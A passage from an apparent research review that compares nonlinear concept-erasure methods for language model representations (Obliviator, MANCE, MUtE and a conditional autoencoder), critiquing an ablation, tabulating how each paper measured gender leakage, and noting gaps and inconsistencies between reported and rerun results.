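The full-space version is meant to show that staying on the surface is what helps, but it also drops the limit on distance. It moves each vector by its component times a fixed factor, the average of the factors that MANCE++ used. Suppose two vectors have components of 0.1 and 10, and MANCE++ moves each by a distance of 1. Its factors are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so the full-space version moves the first vector by about 0.5 and the second by about 50. Vectors may therefore have moved much too far, and this alone could explain the damage. A fair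 test would remove the surface constraint and keep the limit on distance.

### Comparing the results

Akbari et al., Avitan et al. and Simai et al. each claim the best results so far in nonlinear erasure. Each group ran its own comparisons, and the groups measured leakage differently.

| Method | Probe for leakage | Result reported | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviator | Best of three neural networks and seven support vector machines | Worst run | INLP, AdS, kSAL, FaRM, KRaM |
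| MANCE | Two-layer network | Step with the smallest leak within the budget | LEACE, INLP, IGBP, Obliviator |
| MUtE | Standard network from a software library | Average of five evaluations | LEACE, FaRM, KRaM, TaCo, LEOPARD |
| Conditional autoencoder | Best of three five-layer networks | Best of five runs | INLP, kSAL, FaRM, KRaM, LEOPARD, Obliviator |

(AdS is an adversarial method, and IGBP repeatedly moves vectors towards a probe's decision boundary.)

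Nobody has yet compared the three newest methods, the conditional autoencoder, MUtE and MANCE, with one another. MUtE also hasn't been compared with Obliviator, nor MANCE with KRaM or LEOPARD. Numbers from different papers can't fill these gaps. On BERT representations of biographies, for example, the autoencoder has 74% occupation accuracy and MUtE has 70.2%, but the two figures are for different amounts of remaining gender information, measured with different probes, and one is a best run while the other is an average.

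Obliviator does worse than its competitor in both comparisons that include it, but the reruns may understate its performance. Akbari and colleagues, who developed it, needed 483 seconds to bring gender in BERT's vectors down to chance without task labels. In Simai and colleagues' rerun, a single round took 100 seconds on a faster processor, and they allowed up to 15 rounds, so the two groups must have trained it on very different schedules. Their results also seem to differ. Akbari and colleagues describe only a mild loss of occupation accuracy on DeepSeek's vectors when task labels are available, while the rerun reached at most about 70%, down from 84.8% before editing. These differences don't overturn the autoencoder's lead, which appears on all four language models, but the true margin could be smaller than 13 to 18 points. The claimed speed advantage is less secure, because the autoencoder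 took 549 seconds on BERT, longer than the 483 seconds Akbari and colleagues report for Obliviator.

The methods also differ in the size of their output. LEACE, MUtE and MANCE return vectors of the original size, which researchers can put back into the network. Obliviator and the autoencoder return shorter codes that suit a separate classifier. Occupation accuracy is therefore the wrong basis for choosing a method to test whether a language model relies on a concept.
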